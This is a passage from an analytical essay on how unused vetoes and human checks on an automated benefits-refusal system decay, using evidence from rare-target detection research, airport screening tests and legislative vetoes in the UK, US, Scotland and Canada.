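Weingast and Moran (1982) applied similar reasoning to the US Congress in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. Critics had argued that federal agencies did as they pleased, citing how rarely Congress held hearings on them and how little its members often knew about their work. Weingast and Moran replied that Congress would behave the same way if it were in firm control. Hearings are expensive, and an agency that fears punishment by Congress, the "club behind the door", gives Congress little reason to punish it. In *The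 congressional-bureaucratic system*, Weingast (1984) wrote that much of the earlier evidence "is not evidence at all".

Weingast and Moran looked at whether an agency's work changed when its overseers' preferences did, to tell control from neglect. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In 1979 the Senate publicly rebuked the FTC for overreaching, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations and a proposed rule on advertising to children. Many people concluded that Congress had finally noticed an agency out of control.

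But after the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC in 1977 had sat on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score on a liberal lobby group's 100-point scale fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted, and the new one objected before the agency could change course. Figures for 1964 to 1976 fit this explanation, since the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer lending law when the subcommittee's scores were higher.

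The test is clever, but a change in public opinion could have affected both the senators and the FTC. According to *Moe*, a set of study notes on adambrown.info, the political scientist Terry Moe replied that the theory shows only that Congress could control agencies this way, not that it does. He also thought it neglected other institutions that influence agencies.

The benefits agency can run a better test than Weingast and Moran could, because it can deliberately change the overseer's preferences. It could announce that officers will now block any refusal based on a wage record with a different address, then see whether the team changes the matching before an officer blocks a refusal. The table combines this test with two other checks.

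| Why nobody has used the veto | Careful recheck of a random sample | Seeded test of the officers | Officers announce a new objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decisions are good anyway | Few mistakes | Either result is possible | The team may not react |
| The team avoids what officers would block | Few mistakes | Officers catch most planted errors | The team changes the system |
| The officers have stopped looking | Few or many mistakes | Officers miss most planted errors | The team reacts only if it doesn't know |

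A veto may go unused both because the decisions are good and because nobody is checking them. In that case, nobody is harmed yet, and the agency has no reason to suspect that its veto has stopped working.

### When checking stops paying

An agency can reach that state without anyone being lazy. Let p be the chance that a decision is bad, d the chance that a check catches it if it is, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the check. Checking a decision pays only if

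p × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong refusal does $10,000 of harm, and a ten-minute check costs $5 of an officer's time and catches 90% of mistakes. If one refusal in 100 is wrong, each check saves $90 on average. Checking breaks even when

p = 5 ÷ (0.9 × 10,000) = 1/1,800

Once mistakes are rarer than that, a manager who wants to use officers' time well will move them to other work.

This becomes a problem if the system gets worse again. Suppose one refusal in 2,000 is wrong when the officers stop checking, and a later software update raises this to one in 200. Each check would then save $45, nine times its cost. But the officers would learn of the rise mainly through their own checks. Their latest figures still show one in 2,000, and every month without a block seems to confirm that rate. The team may also notice that nobody is checking and test its next update less thoroughly.

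The condition also leaves out what the agency gains when one caught mistake leads it to others. If catching one wrong match leads the agency to a hundred others, L is $1 million, and checking pays for itself until mistakes are rarer than one in 180,000. The agency therefore has good reason to keep checking long after the savings from correcting single mistakes stop covering the cost of the checks.

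But officers have an incentive not to check, because they do the work of checking while claimants suffer most of the harm from a mistake. If a missed mistake causes an officer only about $100 worth of trouble, checking isn't worth the officer's effort when fewer than one refusal in 18 is wrong, and a bad system could easily stay below that rate.

### The verifier's dilemma

Researchers who study blockchains, which are shared records of transactions kept by many computers, described the same problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma. Until 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum relied on "miners", who raced to solve puzzles so they could add the next block of transactions. The miners were also supposed to check one another's blocks. But, as *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) explains, they earned rewards only for solving a puzzle first, so a miner could get ahead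 by skipping slow checks.

According to *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), a miner who skips checking risks building on an invalid block. If other miners check, they disregard both that block and the new one, and the miner who skipped the check loses the reward.

Suppose checking takes 5% of a miner's time and one block in 1,000 is invalid. A miner who skips the checks gains about 5% more chances at a reward and loses about one reward in 1,000, so skipping is the better bet even when other miners check. If all miners stop checking, skipping carries no penalty, because nobody is left to reject an invalid block. The network can then agree on an incorrect record.

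In a benefits agency, each group could rely on the others to catch mistakes. Officers may assume that the software team tests its updates, the team may assume that officers read the refusals, and both may assume that a claimant with a good case will appeal. Officers also have less incentive to check than miners do, because a miner who builds on an invalid block can lose money within minutes, while an officer who lets a wrong refusal through usually loses nothing.

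### Missing what seldom appears

Even officers who keep checking may miss a larger share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for particular objects, a simplified version of screening luggage or X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

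Professionals make the same mistake. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, says that specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The medical evidence is mixed, though, since Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

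People are worst at spotting things they almost never see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the paper behind these figures, draws on millions of trials. A game is very different from office work, and some rare items may also have been harder to see. But one wrong refusal in 1,800 is a rate of about 0.06%, well within the range where players missed most items.

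This changes the checking condition, because d falls along with p. Suppose one refusal in 1,000 is wrong and each check costs $5. If officers catch 90% of mistakes, each check saves $9 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If they catch only 27%, as the players did, each check saves only $2.70. The break-even point moves from one mistake in 1,800 to one in 540, so a manager who measures the officers' results honestly will stop the checks sooner.

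Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other things, but made them want much more evidence before reporting one. The size of this shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Few studies tested targets rarer than one in 100. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, instead attributes the misses to drifting attention.

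If Caruso and colleagues are right, officers who miss mistakes are still able to recognise them, and the agency needs to change what they expect. The shift was larger when researchers told people after each answer whether it was correct, since nearly every message confirmed there had been nothing to find. A veto holder rarely gets such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem in an office. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as targets. An officer who has seen no serious mistakes for months might similarly start blocking refusals over a badly worded sentence.

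Fleck and Mitroff found that some people notice a rare target but still answer "no" because they respond before they have finished judging the image. They gave half of their 20 participants a key to correct their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, people with the key missed 10% of targets, and people without it missed 31%. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that being able to correct an answer did not help in harder searches. Letting officers reopen a file during the 24-hour hold is easy and worth doing, but it can't help an officer who never noticed the mistake.

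### Lost practice and the first refusal

A veto holder also gets little practice. Suppose a manager spends an hour a day checking refusals at ten minutes each, and one refusal in 1,800 is wrong. The manager will meet a wrong refusal about once in 300 working days. A manager who catches 27% of them will block one about every five years. Between blocks, the manager may forget how to trace a wage record to its source, or which form sends a case back. A successor may hold the job for years without blocking anything.

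The first block after a long silence is probably also harder to make than the tenth in a busy month. Colleagues will ask what is different about this case, and the software team may take it as an accusation. Let K be the trouble an officer expects from blocking a decision that turns out to be right, and B the trouble from letting a wrong one through. An officer who wants to avoid trouble blocks only if the chance that the decision is wrong exceeds

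K ÷ (K + B)

If K and B are equal, an officer who is 70% sure that a decision is wrong will block it. If years without a veto have made a mistaken block four times as bad as a missed error, the officer needs to be more than 80% sure and will let the same decision through. This is an argument about incentives, and the size of K in a real office is unknown. But it suggests that an agency should make small, ordinary blocks easy, so that officers have already used the veto when a serious case arises.

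### Seeded tests

A seeded test, which plants known errors among the files, makes bad decisions less rare, gives officers practice, and shows the agency whether they are checking. It also gives officers a personal reason to check. If 1% of files contain planted errors and a check catches 90% of them, a check that takes $5 worth of an officer's effort is worthwhile to the officer once the penalty for missing a planted error reaches about $556. A compulsory day of retraining might be a large enough penalty.

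The best evidence that planted errors improve detection comes from simple laboratory tasks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues added images with known targets to searches for rare letters. In their last experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O, and one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. People improved mainly at finding the letter planted more often. Their detection of it in the real images rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance.

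An agency that plants only address mismatches may therefore make its officers better at spotting those but not wages from the wrong year. It needs to plant varied errors, including kinds that nobody has yet found in the real system. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. In their experiment the feedback wasn't essential, but people who received it did better overall.

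Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they tested whether planted targets could replace having two people read every mammogram. Volunteers searched for letters or for shapes resembling tumours, and the planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling targets from non-targets. In the letter experiment, they also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 without the planted images. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial, although with only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment they could have missed a moderate benefit.

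More false alarms may be acceptable when a mistaken block means only that a second officer looks at the file. The number of planted files matters more to the agency's budget. If its 50 officers check 2,100 refusals and other decisions a day, 21 planted files would bring the share of bad decisions to about 1% and add three and a half hours of work. To reach the 44% in Chen and Howe's experiments, the agency would need 1,650 planted files a day and 39 more officers. The smartphone game suggests that even 1% might help a good deal, but nobody has shown this by raising the frequency of the same item.

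An occasional exercise would not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the rare-target effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they again increased false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of such a burst fades within a few dozen images. The agency would learn from an annual test day how its officers perform on that day, but the test would change little about their performance during the rest of the year.

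### False threats in airport screening

For years, airports have tested screeners during routine work by adding stored pictures of guns, bombs and knives to X-ray images of passengers' luggage, a method called threat image projection. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

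At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the false threats planted in the images they checked. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of these planted images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was highest for loose items in a tray, at 65%, compared with 8% for bags. Some screeners may have learned to recognise signs that an image was planted instead of the threat itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, so a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee good screening.

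Becker and colleagues cite field research in which airports that adopted the method detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt it may differ in other ways, and governments keep much of the performance data secret.

An unused veto can decay, and tests of it can also lose their value if nobody reads the results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, shows how an agency can run tests and learn little from them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA could make fuller use of what its undercover tests had revealed about weaknesses since 2002 (GAO 2008). GAO (2016) told the TSA to collect complete results from its false threat images and analyse them nationally. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that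 TSA offices had not fully documented why they chose particular test scenarios, though the TSA has since shown GAO a method for choosing them.

A realistic claim with a planted error is easier to make than a realistic X-ray. A benefits agency can copy a real claim, swap in another person's wage record and give the copy an ordinary case number. It must make sure that no letter goes out if the officer misses the error.

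### Stop drills

The agency has to halt the system to find out whether a manager can, because planted files don't test this. Stopping all refusals for two hours would delay about 170 letters. Staff could time how long the order took to work, and check whether payments continued and whether the printing firm held back its post. A drill could also reveal an out-of-date telephone number before a real fault occurs.

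The argument for drills is based more on accidents than on experiments. A drill would have exposed Knight Capital's lack of a procedure for disconnecting its router. It might not have helped senior staff decide to disconnect it, because people in an announced drill already know they are supposed to do so.

The agency could also test the decision to stop the system, by planting a batch of faulty refusals without warning the manager and timing how long the manager takes to order a stop. Someone outside the office would have to know about the test, so that a real fault on the same day isn't mistaken for part of it. Regular drills should also make it socially easier to order a stop, since staff will have seen the system switched off and on again without a disaster.

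### Authority that expires

A sunset rule ends a system's authority on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Weingast and Moran describe proposals for US agencies under which Congress would have to vote, perhaps every five years, to keep a programme running. The rule turns a neglected veto into a periodic approval. If nobody at the benefits agency renews the system's authority, it loses its power to refuse claims, so managers have a strong reason to make sure somebody reviews it.

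But people can renew out of habit, as presidents can with national emergencies. Weingast and Moran doubted such reforms for another reason. They thought congressional committees already controlled the agencies, often to benefit their own constituents, so giving the same committees another power would not serve the wider public.

An agency can make it harder to renew a system's authority as a formality by attaching measurable conditions. For example, the system's authority to refuse claims could lapse every six months unless officers had blocked at least 80 of 100 planted errors and the latest stop drill had worked. People who want the system renewed would be tempted to plant easy errors, so they should not write the test.

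### People whose job is to look

The verifier's dilemma arises because checking earns nothing, so the direct answer is to pay for checking. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned them a larger reward. When reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Payment can therefore help, but it doesn't replace planted errors.

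Paying officers only for the real mistakes they find would work badly when the system makes few. If it makes one mistake in every 1,800 files and an officer catches 90% of mistakes, the officer has to check an average of 2,000 files to find one. If checking a file costs $5 of the officer's time, the reward would have to be $10,000 just to cover that time, and an officer could go months without earning one. It is simpler to pay a salary and plant errors to test whether the officer is doing the work.

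The officers who check random samples can serve this purpose if they report to someone other than the manager with the backlog. If they check 60 refusals a day and one refusal in 1,800 is wrong, they will find a mistake about every 33 working days. If the rate rises to one in 200, they will find one about every four days. They would notice the change within weeks, even though checking individual files had long stopped being worthwhile.

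Paying a second person to read each file may add little. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which two people searching the same images tended to miss the same targets, although Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. A second officer will be more useful if they gather different information, for example by telephoning the claimant, than if they read the same screen.

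### Why a quota of refusals misleads

A manager worried about an unused veto might order officers to block at least 1% of the files they check. They check 2,100 files a day, so they would have to block 21. But with one mistake in 1,800, only about one of those 2,100 files contains a bad decision. Even perfect officers would have to block about 20 correct decisions a day to meet the quota, and the team would learn to ignore blocks.

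The quota would also hide a real fault. If an update made 5% of decisions wrong, 105 of those files would contain wrong decisions. Officers could meet the target by blocking 21 of them, so the block rate would be 1% both before and after the update. The number of vetoes is a poor measure of oversight whether it is high or low, because it depends on both the error rate and the officers' willingness to block. Planting errors and rechecking the files that officers blocked makes it possible to tell these two factors apart.

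### Whether approval decays the same way

The checking condition applies to approval as well. A rule can force an officer to press a button, but reading the file still costs $5 and is still worth it only if mistakes are common enough. The rare-target experiments are closer to approval than to a veto, since people had to answer "yes" or "no" to every image. Their results fit with the low catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who met a dangerous command only once. Approval may even cause more of the slips that Fleck and Mitroff studied, because an officer who has pressed "approve" 500 times presses it quickly the next time. A short delay after each approval, during which the officer can take it back, would help correct these slips.

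The two powers differ more when the overseer is absent. If an approving officer stops coming to work, files pile up, claimants telephone, and the manager finds out within days. Decisions still take effect when a veto holder is absent, so there is no backlog for the manager to notice. Approval also leaves a timed record of each decision, and any auditor should notice 300 approvals at two seconds each. Under a veto, the agency can get similar evidence by logging which files officers open and for how long, but it has to set up that logging deliberately.

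An approving officer handles files every day and chooses between "approve" and "refuse" buttons, so a refusal stands out less than a veto. That advantage shrinks if the officer hasn't refused anything for a year. A refusal would then raise the same questions from colleagues as a veto, and the queue of waiting claimants gives the officer another reason to approve.

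## What unused vetoes in government have done

Some governments and parliaments have held a veto for decades without using it. Their records show whether the power still worked when someone tried to use it.

### Annulment and approval in the UK Parliament

The UK Parliament holds both a veto and a power of approval over the same kind of decision. Acts of Parliament often let ministers fill in the details through statutory instruments, which have the force of law. Under the negative procedure, an instrument becomes law when the minister signs it, and either House can annul it, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, the instrument needs Parliament's approval. The Act that gives the minister the power also specifies which procedure applies.

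A minister can bring a negative instrument into force before the 40 days are over, and annulling it then reverses a law already in effect. By convention, ministers wait at least 21 days after presenting an instrument to Parliament before bringing it into force. England (2024), in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, found that 17 of 291 negative instruments had broken this convention in about six months.

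Parliament hardly ever rejects an instrument under either procedure. Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a 2016 lecture by Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, who said that one House or the other had rejected only 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950.

Two ministerial answers make it possible to compare the procedures over ten sessions of the House of Commons. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, gives the number of instruments in each session, and Hansard (2002) lists those that the Commons rejected.

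| House of Commons, 1974–75 to 1983–84 | Instruments needing approval | Instruments under the negative procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,427 | 7,937 |
| Blocked by MPs | 1 | 5 |
| Rate | One in 1,427 | About one in 1,590 |

The numbers are too small to show that either procedure leads to more rejections. The 2002 list may also be incomplete, and the government had asked MPs to annul two of the five negative instruments. Five of the six blocks came between 1975 and 1978, when the Labour government had a tiny majority or none. This suggests MPs' willingness to vote against the government matters more than whether they hold a veto or a power of approval.

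MPs last annulled a statutory instrument in October 1979, when they rejected an order that ended a maximum price for paraffin. They refused to approve a scheme for dock workers in July 1978, and by 2002 they had refused approval only once more, for a railway order in 1996. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, count six annulments by MPs since 1946. Some of their dates differ from those on the 2002 list, but both sources put the last annulment in 1979.

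MPs who want to use the veto also have trouble getting a vote, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. In the 2019–21 session, ministers presented 904 instruments under the negative procedure. MPs tabled motions against 13 of them and debated eight, five of them only after the 40 days had run out. Fox and Fowler point out that nobody has tested whether a vote against an instrument at that stage would bind the government. A benefits agency would create the same problem if it let the software team decide when officers could meet to discuss a veto.

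### Twenty minutes for an approval

The affirmative procedure at least guarantees a debate, but it is usually short. In *Living on a prayer (motion)*, Vangimalla and West (2022) timed the debates of 2019–21. The median Commons debate lasted 20 minutes for instruments that needed approval and 70 minutes for those under the negative procedure. Thirty-seven approval debates lasted ten minutes or less.

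Vangimalla and West suggest that members examine an instrument more closely when they have chosen to debate it. But the comparison doesn't show that a veto makes anyone more careful, because MPs debate a negative instrument only if somebody objects to it, whereas they must debate instruments that need approval even when nobody objects.

Most approval debates take place in temporary committees of 16 to 18 MPs, whom party managers effectively choose. Over about six months from November 2023, these committees debated 154 instruments, while the whole House debated six. A committee votes only on whether it "has considered" the instrument. According to UK Parliament's *Motion to consider the instrument approved (House of Commons)*, the instrument can move to its next stage even if the committee votes no.

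Judging by votes, Commons approval has been close to a formality. But the need for approval changes what happens beforehand, because departments routinely show drafts that need it to parliamentary lawyers before presenting them to Parliament. The lawyers work for a committee that checks whether instruments are lawful and well drafted, but not whether the policy is good. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, published in April 2026, reports that the committee checked 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and drew Parliament's attention to 138. Only one of the 138 was a draft that needed approval. If such drafts made up even a tenth of the instruments checked, and were flagged at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 14.

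Much of this gap probably comes from the lawyers' early reading, although departments may also take more care over drafts that need approval. An approval rule can therefore improve decisions even when the final vote is a formality, if someone competent examines them first. At the benefits agency, requiring addresses to be compared before a refusal reaches an officer would have a similar effect.

In *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023), the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, wants to replace both procedures with one that sorts instruments by importance. A committee of both Houses would pick out the instruments that deserve closer scrutiny, and these would need approval. Ministers could make the rest law at once. For 30 sitting days afterwards, any member could propose revoking an instrument, unless the whole Commons had already debated and approved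 it. At present, an Act may have fixed the procedure decades before a minister makes an instrument under it. In 2023–24, ministers were still making instruments under an Act of 1939.

### The House of Lords and tax credits

An overseer who uses a neglected power may risk losing it. In 2015 the unelected House of Lords refused to let through regulations on tax credits (payments to people with low incomes). The government quickly set up a review, which recommended letting the elected Commons override the Lords. According to Public Law for Everyone's *Parliament, Government and Secondary Legislation* (2016), two Lords committees strongly criticised the plan.

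Members of the Lords can still try to block an instrument. In February 2026 they rejected a motion to block regulations under the Public Order Act by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). Most of them may have supported the regulations, so the result doesn't show that they feared another review.

A power to delay a decision might be easier to use than a power to reject it outright. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* describes a bill that would let the Lords withhold approval until the government had dealt with a particular problem. A benefits officer who can send a file back with a question has a similar option.

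### The revival of the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the US Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress used this power successfully only once in the Act's first 20 years. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, an agency whose rule is cancelled may not issue a new one "in substantially the same form", and the courts can't review what Congress has done under the Act.

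| Years | Resolutions that became law | President whose agencies made the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 1, in 2001 | Clinton |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Obama |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump |
| 2022–2024 | 0 | Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden |

President Trump signed 38 of these 42 resolutions, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The 22 resolutions in 2025 made up about 31% of the 72 public laws that the National Archives' *119th Congress* lists for that year's session. At least one more resolution became law in April 2026.

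Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 repeal resolutions that presidents vetoed, and all 17 rules survived. President Biden vetoed 11 of them in 2023 and 2024. Members of Congress introduced more than 200 resolutions in those two years, a record according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, but none became law. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote, which has also kept Congress from ending national emergencies.

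That obstacle disappears when a new president from the other party takes office with a friendly majority in both chambers. The Act gives the new Congress a fresh chance to cancel rules from the last 60 legislative days of the previous session, which can span several months. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) describes the fast-track procedure that makes this practical by limiting debate in the Senate, where a minority can otherwise delay a bill indefinitely.

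But a change of party control alone didn't revive the Act. In 2009 the Democrats took over the presidency from the Republicans and held both chambers, yet Congress cancelled no rules. In 2017 the Republicans had much the same legal tools and strongly wanted to cut regulation. After they cancelled 16 rules, both parties knew that the method worked.

In 2025 Congress extended the power to decisions that agencies had not regarded as rules. The Interior Department, for example, had never sent Congress its land-use plans. Members asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the Congressional Review Act applied (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Congressional Review Act*, 2026). *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists several land decisions that became open to disapproval because the GAO classified them as rules.

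Congress also used the Act against three permissions that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards, one of them from 2023. Both the GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that these were not rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). A revived veto can therefore be used more broadly than its creators intended, especially if no court can review its use.

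The Act's history is strong evidence that a veto power can survive long disuse, but weaker evidence that it restrains a sitting president. Congress has used the Act almost entirely against rules written by officials who had already left government. Agencies may still respond to the Act by finishing important rules before the last 60 legislative days, an effect that a count of resolutions would not include. A benefits agency could similarly give each new manager 60 days to cancel matching rules that a predecessor approved, since the new manager would have less reason to defend an old mistake.

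### The REINS Act

Under the REINS Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed several times since 2011, major rules would no longer take effect by default. These are mainly rules with an effect of at least $100 million a year on the economy. Both chambers would have to approve each one within 70 legislative days, and the president would have to sign the approval. In an emergency, the president could let a rule take effect for 90 days without that approval.

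Under the Congressional Review Act, stopping a rule that the sitting president supports takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Under the proposed REINS Act, 218 representatives or 51 senators would be enough, and the rule would also fail if either chamber ran out of time to vote on it.

Supporters argue that elected legislators should answer for rules that cost so much. An agency that needed votes would also have more reason to explain its rule and listen to the people who must follow it. And Congress would have to deal with a rule while the officials who wrote it were still in office, instead of waiting for a new president.

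Opponents reply that legislators have neither the time nor the technical knowledge to judge these rules. If agencies issued 70 major rules in a year, Congress would need to pass almost as many approvals as all the laws it passed in its 2025 session. A rule that limits a poisonous chemical could fail because the Senate was busy with a budget. If the bill also covered repeals, an outdated rule could survive for the same reason.

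The argument from defaults doesn't settle this dispute. A rule on chemicals costs manufacturers money, but delaying it leaves other people exposed to the chemical, and which does more harm varies from one major rule to the next.

The UK's experience also suggests that approval under the REINS Act could become as routine as it is in the Commons when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. If the parties share control, one chamber might block good and bad rules alike. In either case, the Act would make Congress formally responsible for major rules without ensuring that it judged them on their merits.

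### The first use of section 35

Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets the UK government's Scottish Secretary block a bill that the Scottish Parliament has passed. Nobody used this power for more than 20 years. In December 2022, the Scottish Parliament passed a bill that made it simpler for people to change their legal sex. The Scottish Secretary, Alister Jack, blocked it on 17 January 2023, and the Scottish government asked a court to overturn his order.

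The Scottish Secretary can veto a bill only on the grounds in section 35, not merely because the UK government dislikes it. Under one ground, which Scottish Legal News' *Scottish government loses first court battle over gender recognition bill* quotes, the bill must change the law on matters reserved to the UK Parliament, and the minister must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change would harm the way that law works.

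Jack won in court in December 2023. According to the Institute for Government's *The use of Section 35 of the Scotland Act*, the judge, Lady Haldane, rejected the argument that he had acted because of a policy disagreement. She asked instead whether he had rational reasons for the order. In a passage that UnHerd (2023) quotes, she called section 35 "an intrinsic part" of the arrangement that gave Scotland its own parliament.

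The UK government kept its power despite the long disuse, because the court decided the case on the words of the Act and on Jack's reasons. The power was also easy to use. One minister could make the order, and government lawyers already had reason to read Scottish bills, since they have four weeks after a bill passes to challenge it in the Supreme Court on other grounds. This is only one case, however, and it is little help in explaining why the power went unused in earlier years. Scottish ministers may have avoided bills that would have provoked a veto, or they may never have wanted to pass one.

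MPs in London had their own veto over Jack's order, which was a statutory instrument under the negative procedure. Fowler (2023) reports in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* that 52 MPs from five parties signed a motion against it. The Commons held an emergency debate on Jack's decision soon after he announced it, but did not debate the order itself before the deadline for overturning it.

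### Canada's power to disallow provincial laws

Canada's federal government has a similar power over the provinces, but most scholars believe it can no longer use that power. Under the Constitution Act of 1867, the federal cabinet can disallow any provincial law within a year of receiving it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* counts 112 disallowed laws. The cabinet considered some of these laws unconstitutional and others contrary to federal policy or to "reason, justice and natural equity".

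Dalwood (2024) gives figures for three periods, from which the yearly rates follow.

| Period | Provincial laws disallowed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1867–1896 | 65 | 2.2 |
| 1896–1920 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 1920–1943 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Since 1943 | 0 | 0 |

The last provincial law that Canada's federal government disallowed came from Alberta and restricted land dealings with "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a religious community. By then, use of the power had been declining for decades, apart from a brief revival after 1935 against Alberta's new Social Credit government. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's Anti-Religious Symbols Act* (2019) explains that later prime ministers refused to disallow a law if the courts could decide whether the province had the authority to pass it.

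The courts took over only part of what disallowance had done. They could strike down a law that exceeded a province's powers, but an unjust law could be within those powers. This problem came up again in 2019, when Quebec passed Bill 21, which bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec invoked a clause of the constitution that shields a law from many challenges based on individual rights. Some opponents therefore called on the federal government to disallow the law, but the government didn't.

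Canada's constitution still contains the power of disallowance. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019), a 1971 reform package that would have removed the power failed, and the large changes of 1982 left it in place. Scholars who regard it as obsolete rely on a constitutional convention, an unwritten rule that politicians treat as binding. Canadian courts recognise conventions but don't enforce them, so a new disallowance might be lawful and still provoke a political crisis.

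The scholars' conclusion is open to challenge, because disuse alone doesn't create a convention. Politicians must also believe that using the power would be wrong. A cabinet may leave the power unused only to avoid a quarrel with a province, and a later cabinet might accept that quarrel. Dalwood argues for reviving the power. But any prime minister who tried would have to justify breaking with more than 80 years of practice, a difficulty the Scottish Secretary did not face in 2023.

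### What kept some powers alive

Disuse did not legally end any of these powers, yet politicians returned to some and left others alone.

| Power | What it takes to use it | Longest period without use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment by the Commons | A majority, and usually time that the government grants | Since 1979 | MPs still propose it but don't succeed |
| Congressional Review Act | A majority in both chambers and the president's signature | 2001 to 2017 | Congress used it 38 times from 2017 to 2025 under Trump |
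| Section 35 | An order by one minister, with reasons | 1999 to 2023 | A court upheld the first use |
| Canadian disallowance | A decision by the federal cabinet | Since 1943 | Most scholars consider it obsolete |

All four powers have a clear legal text, so that can't explain the difference, but it does explain why the powers could survive at all. Jack could point to section 35 in court, and Congress had a ready-made procedure in 2017, although few of its members had ever seen it succeed.

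Ease of use only partly explains how often a veto is used. A Canadian cabinet can disallow a provincial law without a vote in Parliament, yet none has done so since 1943. The Congressional Review Act requires both chambers and the president to agree, yet it has become the most used of the four. The political consequences seem to matter more than the procedure. A new US president faces almost no backlash for cancelling an opponent's rules, whereas a Canadian prime minister who disallowed a provincial law would anger a whole province.

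The strongest common factor in these cases is that the veto holder wants the decision overturned. MPs in the UK governing party usually want their government's statutory instruments to survive, so they have little reason to annul them. A clearly written veto in a benefits agency is similarly limited if the manager who holds it is judged by how fast claims move, because that manager also has little reason to use it.

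Someone who holds a veto must also know there is something to veto. For decades, Congress did not block the Interior Department's land plans, partly because the department never submitted them. In the UK, MPs debate few statutory instruments, but staff check nearly all of them for legal faults, so a member who wants to object can start from the staff's report.

The hardest cases seem to depend on whether other people accept the power. The Scottish government took its objection to court and lost, which strengthened section 35. In Canada, federal politicians themselves let the courts replace disallowance, and most scholars came to agree. The reaction to the 2015 tax credit vote shows that acceptance can also weaken quickly after a power is used.

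These explanations rely on hindsight and on only four powers, which differ in many other ways. People also still write about all four. Some vetoes may have disappeared so completely that nobody studies them, and leaving those out would make unused powers look more durable than they are.

### How far the comparison reaches

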